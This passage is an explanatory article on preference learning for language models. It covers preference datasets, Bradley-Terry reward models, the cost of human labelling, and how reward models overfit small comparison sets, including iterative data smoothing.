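# Data Augmentation for Preference Learning

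## What is preference learning, and what does a preference dataset contain?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from people's choices to predict which of several options they would prefer. Search engines use it to rank results, and online shops use it to recommend products. It also plays a large part in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers use the recorded choices to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people like.

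Preferences are useful when a task has no correct answer to check against. A program can check the solution to an equation, but it can't determine which of two poems is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks the reader to pick one. Preferences also help when a result is easier to judge than to produce. Few people could program a simulated robot to do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

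The approach grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and a poor rule leads to behaviour that scores well without achieving the intended goal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern alternative to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's comparisons. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later and now also covers other kinds of feedback, such as corrections and remarks in plain language.

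### A single comparison

A preference comparison is one record that holds a prompt (the request), two responses, and a label for the response that a person preferred. The usual names for the two are the chosen and the rejected response. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, has a very small example:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A question about the capital of France |
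| Chosen response | "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." |
| Rejected response | "Paris." |

Both answers are correct. "Chosen" means only that an annotator (a person who supplies labels) preferred that response to the alternative shown, and a comparison can be useful even when both responses are wrong. Another annotator might well have picked the one-word answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that people give preference labels under instructions and time pressure, that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that some will reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

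Records in working datasets are much longer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA. A little under half are general requests. The rest concern programming, science and mathematics, or come from conversations in 13 languages other than English. The prompt is often a whole conversation. Prompts average 2,638 characters and responses average 1,695. The two responses in each pair come from different language models.

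Three to five people then marked each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three marks that were closest together and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. They rounded the average of the three to a whole number, so marks of +1, +1 and −1, which average 0.33, became 0, a tie. The published data includes ties, but the researchers left them out when training reward models. According to Lambert, most developers also discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction.

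Preference records can also compare behaviour. A clip, which is a short sequence of observations and actions, takes the place of each response, and there is no prompt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such records to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A person could pick either clip, call them equally good, or declare them impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds per judgement on average. In one demonstration, the researchers gave 900 judgements in less than an hour, and from these a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, without anyone writing a rule for what counts as a backflip.

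### From comparisons to scores

People's recorded choices cover only the responses they compared, so developers train a reward model to score new ones. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into the score.

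No annotator has supplied such scores, so training has to work back to them from the choices. The link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge picks item i over item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, dividing top and bottom by the chosen item's strength gives the Bradley–Terry model in its usual form:

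P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any predictions, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings gives the odds of a win.

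Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. It does so by reducing a loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred)

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Other margins give these values:

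| Margin | P(chosen preferred) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

At a margin of 0, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, so a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.69. Confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses. Training minimises the average loss over the whole dataset.

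The formula allows for disagreement. If two in three people prefer the longer answer about Paris, the average loss over their judgements is smallest at a margin of 0.69, where the predicted probability is two thirds. This margin is the same whether the third person had different tastes or clicked the wrong button.

Christiano and colleagues applied the same formula to clips, scoring each clip by adding up the rewards at each moment. They modified the formula to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The original formula treats a mistake as almost impossible when the difference in scores is large.

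### What the scores are for

Once trained, a reward model can score any number of responses in place of a human judge. In RLHF, the language model being trained (the policy) generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because the scores only estimate what people want, and optimizing for them too strongly can lower the true quality of the responses (overoptimization).

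Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, leaving the language model unchanged. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the one with 0.7.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but scores each response by dividing its probability under the model being trained by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. Training therefore raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

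### Overfitting and held-out loss

A low loss on the comparisons a model was trained on is weak evidence that it has learned what people prefer, because a large model can also fit quirks of those examples. Developers therefore keep some comparisons out of training and test the model on them. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people judged responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. Without its longest samples, the dataset has 70,781 comparisons for training and 3,805 for testing. A model's average loss is called its training loss on the first set and its held-out loss on the second.

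The training loss and the held-out loss both start near 0.69, and both fall while the model learns patterns that hold for people's choices in general. Overfitting is when the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss stays high or rises. Suppose the chosen response in a small dataset happens to be the longer one in nearly every pair. A reward model could reach a low training loss by scoring length alone, but it would then do badly on new pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Researchers often also report accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

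Some gap between the two losses is normal. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons for each of their reward models and tuned a penalty on large weights (the model's adjustable numbers) to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. With a training loss of 0.31, that would allow a held-out loss of 0.34 to 0.47. For language models, developers commonly go through the training comparisons only once, as Lambert notes. Such measures limit overfitting but add no information about what people prefer. More comparisons would add information but require more human labour.

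### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means adding training examples derived from existing data, without collecting new human labels. Kaufmann and colleagues list it among the ways to get more out of existing preference data. A familiar example from image recognition is flipping a photograph of a cat from left to right. The 	new picture still shows a cat, so the old label fits. The flip is a label-preserving transformation, which is a change assumed to leave the human answer the same. Whether that assumption holds depends on the task. In letter recognition, for example, it can fail because a flipped b looks like a d.

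It is much harder to find a change as safe as the flip for preferences between texts. The label describes how two responses compare, and a small change of wording in one of them can reverse the judgement. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a box is both alive and dead until someone looks. One response correctly explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Another replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which gives a probability of 0.5025 that the correct one is preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored higher than both, at 4.66. If a paraphrasing program had made the same swap in a chosen response, it would have produced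 a new example with a false label, and this reward model would not have helped catch it.

Newer reward models do better on the test. The best overall accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured was about 70%. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reached 82.4% with a reward model built on a 70-billion-parameter language model, which still ranked more than one pair in six incorrectly. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

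Chen and colleagues separate material differences between two responses, which affect factual correctness, sound reasoning or obedience to explicit instructions, from immaterial ones such as length and decorative formatting. This suggests that augmentation should alter only immaterial features. However, people sometimes choose a response for its immaterial features, as they did with the longer answer about Paris, whose extra words are close to filler. The prompt can also make a trivial feature material. In another example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. The chosen response opens with "the ocean covers most of our planet", and the rejected one opens with the same words but a capital T. Adding ordinary capitals to the chosen response would be harmless in almost any other record, but here it would remove the only reason for preferring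 it.

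## Why are human preference labels expensive and slow to gather?

Developers who need comparisons usually buy them from data vendors, such as Scale AI or Surge AI, which recruit and manage annotators. Lambert describes such a purchase from the buyer's side in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. This is one practitioner's account of an industry that publishes little about itself, so other projects may run differently.

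### A labelling project from start to finish

First, the developer has to find a vendor. Vendors can organize a limited number of annotators and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Even after signing a contract, according to Lambert, some vendors have supplied the agreed data only when the buyer threatened legal or financial action.

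The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. Outsiders rarely see these instructions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but Lambert notes that they are no longer public. Wang and colleagues published theirs for HelpSteer3-Preference, which required annotators to skip any prompt that asked for medical, legal or financial advice, needed an answer of more than 2,000 words, or requested unsafe content, even if the request was for fiction, such as a novelist asking how a hero could build a bomb.

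Small choices in the instructions affect what a model can learn from the labels. For programming questions, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. They then trained a reward model on only these coding comparisons and tested it on the coding part of JudgeBench, where each pair has one correct answer and one wrong answer. It picked the correct answer in 54.8% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that annotators rewarded style, while the test counted only correctness. A developer who noticed this mismatch after the labels were delivered would have to pay for new ones.

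Labeling is also hard to schedule. Buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and they can't easily postpone if their model is running late, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months in advance.

Vendors deliver the data in weekly batches. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks. The early weeks are mostly for calibration, when the buyer and vendor review the annotators' work and narrow down the goals and methods. The buyer throws out much of the data from these weeks because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the new comparisons improve its model. A buyer without a working training setup can't tell the vendor what to change, but the remaining batches keep coming. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a final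 model.

HelpSteer3-Preference took longer than six weeks. Annotation started in August 2024, and NVIDIA released the dataset in March 2025.

### Reading, checking and writing

Comparing two written answers takes far longer than comparing two short video clips, which takes a few seconds. An average record in HelpSteer3-Preference, including the prompt, has 6,028 characters. At 250 words a minute, those roughly 1,000 English words take four minutes to read.

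Annotators need more time to read longer conversations and answers. The average comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference has 3,677 characters, and the average in its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, is 64% longer. Programming comparisons in the newer dataset average 7,545 characters, and few people can read unfamiliar code as fast as prose.

Annotators also have to check what they read. Wang and colleagues encouraged them to look up facts with a search engine but prohibited language models, which would have replaced human judgment with a model's output. The full task included five ratings for each of the two responses, 50 to 250 words on how helpful each one was, and 10 to 50 words explaining the final choice, so annotators wrote at least 110 words per comparison. A preference label doesn't require the ratings or longer explanations, but even a short written reason makes it harder to click through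 a task without reading it.

### What annotators earn

Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average pay for AI training work at $31 an hour in early 2026, based on figures from job sites. Mercor is a vendor whose contractors tend to earn more. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, reports that the company claims an average of $86 an hour, with advertised rates from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

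Some specialists cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Pay also varies widely within a field. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed rates for work in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. All these figures cover AI training work in general, not just comparing responses.

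Developers pay such rates because an annotator has to understand an answer to judge it. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The final dataset uses three judgements for each comparison, which averages about 19 per person. Some people surely did far more than others, but the vendors had to recruit and screen a large workforce for a modest number of judgements each.

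### Disagreement and repeated labels

One person's choice is an unreliable guide to what people in general prefer, so careful projects pay several annotators to judge the same pair. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular response 75% of the time. A majority of three then picks it with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

and a majority of five does so with probability 0.90. Five times the labour therefore reduces the error rate from 25% to 10%. The benefit is smaller when annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, because their mistakes then coincide.

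Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement people would reach by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The version used for HelpSteer3-Preference weights disagreement by the square of the distance between two marks, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The dataset scored 0.89 overall, 0.90 for programming and 0.86 for languages other than English.

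These figures don't mean that two annotators chose the same response 89% of the time. They also make the original judgements look more consistent than they were, because the researchers calculated the figures after removing outlying marks and pairs with large disagreements. If five people give a pair the marks +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, the three closest marks are +2, +2 and +1, so the pair stays in the dataset as a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five preferred the first. Such filtering removes careless mistakes but can also remove a minority's considered opinion.

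Disagreement also costs money because the buyer discards annotations it has paid for. Wang and colleagues dropped a pair of responses, along with the other annotators' work on it, if even one annotator declared both responses invalid.

The vendor can also influence the marks. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled the English and programming tasks, most often said that one response was "better". Those from Translated, who handled the other languages, gave more hedged judgements, which averaged near a tie more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to take firmer positions, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality. A buyer who combines data from two vendors has to work out which explanation applies before treating their marks as equivalent.

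Quality control includes screening annotators before they start, reviewing their work and removing those who perform badly. Pay and working conditions also affect quality. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, covers unpaid training time, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. An annotator who has to hurry through 1,000 words is more likely to choose by length or formatting, which are quick to compare.

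### A worked budget

The cost of a set of comparisons is roughly

cost = comparisons × hours per judgement × annotators × hourly pay ÷ share of the price that reaches annotators

Labeling 10,000 comparisons with three annotators each, the minimum for HelpSteer3-Preference, would take 5,000 hours if each judgement took 10 minutes, with four for reading and six for checking facts and writing a short reason. At $31 an hour, wages would come to $155,000. The vendor also charges for its own services. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts payments to contractors at 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If wages made up 65% of the vendor's price, the buyer would pay about $238,000, or $24 per comparison.

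The next table changes one input at a time:

| Case | Total for 10,000 comparisons | Per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $31 an hour, 10 minutes, three annotators | $238,000 | $24 |
| Five annotators | $397,000 | $40 |
| 30 minutes per judgement | $715,000 | $72 |
| $86 an hour | $662,000 | $66 |
| $170 an hour | $1,308,000 | $131 |
| $400 an hour | $3,077,000 | $308 |

Doubling any of these inputs doubles the cost, so the input that varies most has the largest effect. For written answers, that is hourly pay. Hiring civil rights attorneys at the top advertised rate multiplies the cost by 13, while going from three annotators to five raises it by two thirds. Difficult questions tend to raise both pay and time. If physicists at $170 an hour needed 30 minutes per judgement, each comparison would cost about $392. Time matters most when the tasks are very different. At $31 an hour,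 a four-second judgement of two video clips costs about 3 cents in wages.

The budget excludes the cost of the developer's own staff and of the data it rejects. If the developer rejected one comparison in five, each usable one would cost $30 instead of $24. Many new teams avoid this expense by using much cheaper labels from models.

At these prices, Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy about 21,000 comparisons at $31 an hour, 7,600 at $86 or 1,600 at $400. Judging 21,000 comparisons takes about 10,500 hours, which 44 people working full time could finish in six weeks. Judging can therefore go quickly once enough qualified people are available. Finding them, agreeing on instructions and calibrating their work are harder to speed up, because each step depends on the one before.

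### How little each label contains

A label that records only which of two responses won carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. It carries less if the result was easy to predict. When the first response has a probability p of winning, the average information in the label is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is 0.5 but only 0.47 when p is 0.9, and annotators' mistakes lower it further. Paying people to confirm that a good answer beats an obviously bad one is therefore poor value. The most informative pairs are close ones, which are also the hardest to judge and the likeliest to divide annotators.

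In the budget's starting case, the buyer spends $238,000 on at most 10,000 bits of preference information. That is 1,250 bytes, less than the text of an average response in HelpSteer3-Preference. The dataset also contains the prompts and responses, but a developer can generate more responses without asking anyone to judge them.

Annotators know more than the label records. A six-point scale can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and a written reason can identify which sentence was wrong. Wang and colleagues made some use of preference strength by training with a Bradley–Terry loss that gives strong preferences more weight. Lambert also mentions labels for individual words and training on written criticism, but these complicate collection.

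### Why developers have to buy again

A developer can reuse old comparisons, but they can become less useful as the model changes. Suppose an early version often gets dates wrong. Annotators reject those answers, and the reward model learns to give false dates a low score. After more training, the model rarely makes that mistake, and its answers differ mainly in how well they explain the causes of an event. Few of the old comparisons show which explanations annotators prefer, so the reward model can't score the new answers reliably.

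For this reason, developers prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses written by the model in training or a close relative of it. The term has a stricter meaning in reinforcement learning, where the data for each update comes from the most recent version of the policy. Annotators couldn't keep up with that, so developers collect new comparisons in stages. Lambert cites Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, whose developers gathered preference data in 14 stages. The need for fresh responses also makes a late model troublesome for a buyer of preference data, because the annotators are ready before the responses they should judge exist.

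On-policy data is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. Lambert believes it is particularly important for effective RLHF but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". Some results for HelpSteer3-Preference suggest that older data from unrelated models can still be very useful. Its responses came from 17 models, none from the Llama family. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used a reward model trained on its English and programming comparisons to improve Llama 3.3, and Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. They didn't run the same experiment with comparisons between Llama's own responses, so the result doesn't show how much better on-policy data would have been.

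Labels age more visibly over longer periods. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and by 2025 Wang and colleagues considered its quality low, partly because the models that wrote its responses were weak compared with newer ones. Labels can also become wrong when facts change. The instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference include a question about how many times Spain has won the European football championship. "Three" was correct until Spain won again in July 2024, so a label favouring that answer would now train a reward model to prefer an incorrect response.

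### The move towards written criteria

AI companies now also pay experts to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular request. 科技迷M (2026) reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that companies have paid professionals billions of dollars for this work. On one Mercor project, several hundred people made up requests that users might send to a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

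The report attributes the change to a weakness in earlier chatbots. Training on people's ratings made them good at sounding clever but left them too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs and a model can learn from repeated attempts. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies are paying experts to create something close to one. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive, also discusses why AI developers need rubrics more than raw text. Mercor profits from that demand, but its contractors' daily work fits the description. Angelo reports that they use detailed rubrics to grade models on small professional tasks, such as drafting a legal brief.

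A rubric can lower the cost of expert feedback per response because developers can reuse it. If an expert paid $86 an hour spends three hours writing one, the wages come to $258, far more than for a single comparison in the starting case. But if the developer applies it to 100 responses, including those of a model that doesn't exist yet, the cost is $2.58 per response plus grading. A list of ten yes-or-no criteria can also yield up to ten bits per response and show where an answer went wrong. Mercor reuses its experts' work by grading different developers' models on one set of tasks and rubrics.

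Rubrics don't remove the need for comparisons, however. Each one covers a single request or a narrow type of task, and a person or a model still has to do the grading. Someone also has to weigh the criteria against each other, since two legal briefs might each meet eight out of ten but fail on different ones. For a poem or a tone of voice, experts may recognize the better version without being able to write down why.

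Companies also still pay for people's direct choices. Arena, which asks users to compare anonymous chatbots, began selling such tests to businesses and reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months, according to Lambert. Its customers mainly buy evaluations of finished models, so the figure is weak evidence about demand for training data. But it suggests they still want to know which answer people prefer, even when they can grade answers in other ways.

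## Why does a model trained on few comparisons overfit?

A few human choices rarely reflect what people in general prefer, but the usual training loss pushes a model to reproduce them as closely as possible.

### One pair of responses

Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct margin is log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. A developer doesn't know this and asks n people, of whom k choose A. The training loss on their answers is smallest at

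fitted margin = log(k / (n − k))

With five comparisons, the possible results are:

| People who choose A | Chance | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | +∞ |
| 4 | 38% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10% | −0.41 |
| 1 | 2% | −1.39 |
| 0 | 0.1% | −∞ |

If 73% of people prefer A to B and a model is trained on the choices of five random people, all five will agree about 21% of the time. When they do, widening the margin between the two scores always lowers the training loss, so no finite margin is best. In about one sample in eight, most of the five choose B, and the fitted margin favors B, the less popular option.

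If all five choose A, the losses change as follows while training raises the margin:

| Margin | Training loss | Average loss on new judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.70 |

The loss on new judgements rises because 27% of people prefer B, and the model assigns their choice a lower probability as the margin grows. Beyond a margin of about 2.2, it predicts new judgements worse than a model that has learned nothing. Its accuracy stays at 73% because it picks A at any positive margin.

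In real training, the margin never reaches infinity. The gradient that increases it is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability, which falls from 0.27 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. The final margin therefore depends on when the developer stops training rather than on how many people prefer A.

More comparisons bring the fitted margin closer to the true one. The typical distance between the two is approximately the standard error, 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the true preference rate:

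| Comparisons | Standard error of the margin | Predicted preference for A, within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 40% to 92% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 63% to 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 70% to 76% |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The formula is only a rough guide for small samples, because ten people still all agree 4% of the time. Lopsided preferences also take more data to estimate. If 99% of people prefer A, a sample of 100 people is unanimous 37% of the time.

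Preference datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of one pair. HelpSteer3-Preference merges three judgements into a single label, so a model trained only on the direction of the preference is trained as if every pair were unanimous. If a reward model could set each response's score separately, training would push the gap between the two scores in every pair towards infinity. Actual reward models score responses by features that many responses share, so evidence from one pair can carry over to others, but only as far as the data cover the relevant features.

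### A rare pair in a large dataset

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times and with option 3 only once.

The thousand comparisons determine the margin between options 1 and 2 to within about 0.07. Option 1 wins the single comparison with option 3 with probability 0.73, and its fitted margin over option 3 is then +∞. If option 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27, the fitted margin is −∞ and the reward model ranks option 3 first. A policy that maximizes the score then always chooses option 3 and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

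Having 1,001 comparisons doesn't protect against overfitting because option 3's score appears in only one of them. Training can raise that score without making any other prediction worse. Averaging the loss over the whole dataset makes the gradient from that comparison much smaller, which slows the increase but doesn't change the end result.

If the mix of comparisons stayed the same as the dataset grew, option 3 would eventually appear often enough for its score to settle near its true value. Zhu and colleagues therefore also consider datasets in which rare cases stay rare. For any n above 500, they give option 3 a 1/n chance of appearing in each comparison. With probability at least 0.09, it appears exactly once and wins, in which case the held-out loss can be arbitrarily large.

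Text resembles this second case because new prompts keep introducing topics and kinds of answer that annotators have rarely judged. The risk also grows with the number of rare options. If ten rare options are each compared with option 1 once, the chance that annotators prefer at least one of them to option 1 is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%.

### Iterative data smoothing

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to soften the labels during training. It works as follows:

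1. Give every comparison a label y of 1, which means that the chosen response is certain to win.
2. Train the reward model on these labels for one epoch, which is one pass through the dataset.
3. Use the model to predict the probability q that the chosen response wins.
4. Replace each label with (1 − β)y + βq, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the labels change.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new labels.

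Suppose β is 0.7 and the model gives a chosen response a 60% chance of winning. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss for this comparison is now smallest at a margin of log(0.72 / 0.28), or 0.94, instead of at infinity.

The method relies on the model learning the margins of common pairs faster than those of rare pairs. A common pair appears in hundreds of comparisons, so its margin gets close to its true value while the labels are still near 1. The margin of a rare pair barely moves from zero, which keeps its predicted probability near 0.5. Its label also drifts towards 0.5, where it favours neither option, so the single vote for option 3 loses its influence before it can change the margin much.

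Zhu and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 options. Ordinary training overfitted, while the held-out loss under iterative data smoothing fell until it levelled off. They used only one random seed, so the simulation is weak evidence by itself.

They then relabelled the comparisons in HH-RLHF using a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model (a strong reward model that stands in for human judgement), and trained smaller reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with smoothing the held-out loss kept falling. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, its gold score began to drop after a few thousand steps, whereas it continued to rise with the smoothed one. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training did much less harm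 to held-out accuracy, but the policies from the two methods still differed clearly.

The gold reward model's labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula by design, so the experiment left out much of what makes human labels difficult, such as shared biases. If smoothing runs for long enough, every label reaches 0.5 and every score becomes equal, so the developer has to stop it in time. At the end of each epoch, Zhu and colleagues returned to the saved version of the model that did best on a separate validation set. They also designed a variant that can settle on the true scores, but it overfitted and performed worse in preliminary tests.

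Smoothing keeps the reward model from making a fully confident prediction after one vote, but finding out whether option 3 is any good would take more votes.

### From three options to many features

The same three researchers had earlier worked out how the error depends on the number of features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe each prompt and response by a list of d numbers. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so training has to estimate d weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

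error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. For a fixed δ, the bound is of order √(d/n). The error here is the difference between the estimated and true margins, squared, averaged over the pairs in the dataset and then square-rooted.

The result assumes that

- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model
- the true score really is a weighted sum of the features
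- the features are known and stay the same during training
- the features and the weights have a limited size.

In a language model, this would mean training only the last layer, using features from the second-to-last layer. C rises steeply as the size limits increase, because larger scores allow more lopsided preferences, which are harder to measure.

If d is 4,096, √(d/n) is 0.64 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.32 for 40,000. Neither number is the actual error, because C multiplies both, but C doesn't change their ratio. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons, which would raise the cost in the earlier budget from $238,000 to $952,000. A model with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons for the same bound.

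Even when the average error over the dataset is small, the error on a rare pair can be large. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-option example where always choosing the top-scoring option loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large n is. They recommend subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each score, with the largest penalty for the options that the data cover least. The loss of reward then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. However, this method also overfitted in their 2024 simulation, possibly because the simulation didn't limit the size of the scores.

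More comparisons also can't help if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The model fits each of these with a score gap of about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2, and it has to predict that 88% prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no set of scores fits all three pairs, even though A is clearly the most popular and C the least.

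*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess loss in DPO with three parts: one for a network that is too small, one for preferences that no scores can represent, and one for having too few comparisons. Collecting more data reduces only the third part. A larger network reduces the first but can increase the third, because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. A high held-out loss can therefore have causes other than overfitting, and buying more labels may not reduce it.

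### Noise and coincidence in large networks

Developers usually train the whole network, which breaks the assumption that the features stay the same. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. If d were 6 billion, the √(d/n) bound would be far too large to predict anything. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on deep learning theory, similarly writes that bounds of this general type may be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

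A reward model trained on few comparisons has enough capacity to learn the noise in their labels. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the same share of annotators preferred the more popular response in every pair, that share would be about 84%, because 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. The other 16% of labels would record a minority choice, so a reward model that always favored the more popular response would match about 84% of its training labels. A model could match more only by learning details of individual examples, such as an odd phrase in one prompt, that don't help it predict new choices.

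A network can also learn a pattern that arose by chance. Even if length has no effect on what people choose, they will choose the longer response in eight or more of ten comparisons about 5% of the time. The risk of such a coincidence grows with the number of features. With 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no features, the chance that at least one perfectly separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones is 86% for ten comparisons and 0.2% for 20. These figures are only illustrations because real features overlap, but a large network can form far more than 1,000 features.

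The link between length and preference may also be real, because annotators often like longer answers. More comparisons from the same annotators would then strengthen the model's reliance on length, and held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, since they reflect the same preference. Pairs built to remove such cues, which a later section covers, are a better remedy.

Overfitting to individual annotators seems to have been a smaller problem for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups.

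### One pass through the data

InstructGPT's reward model tended to overfit after one epoch. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted even sooner, during the first epoch.

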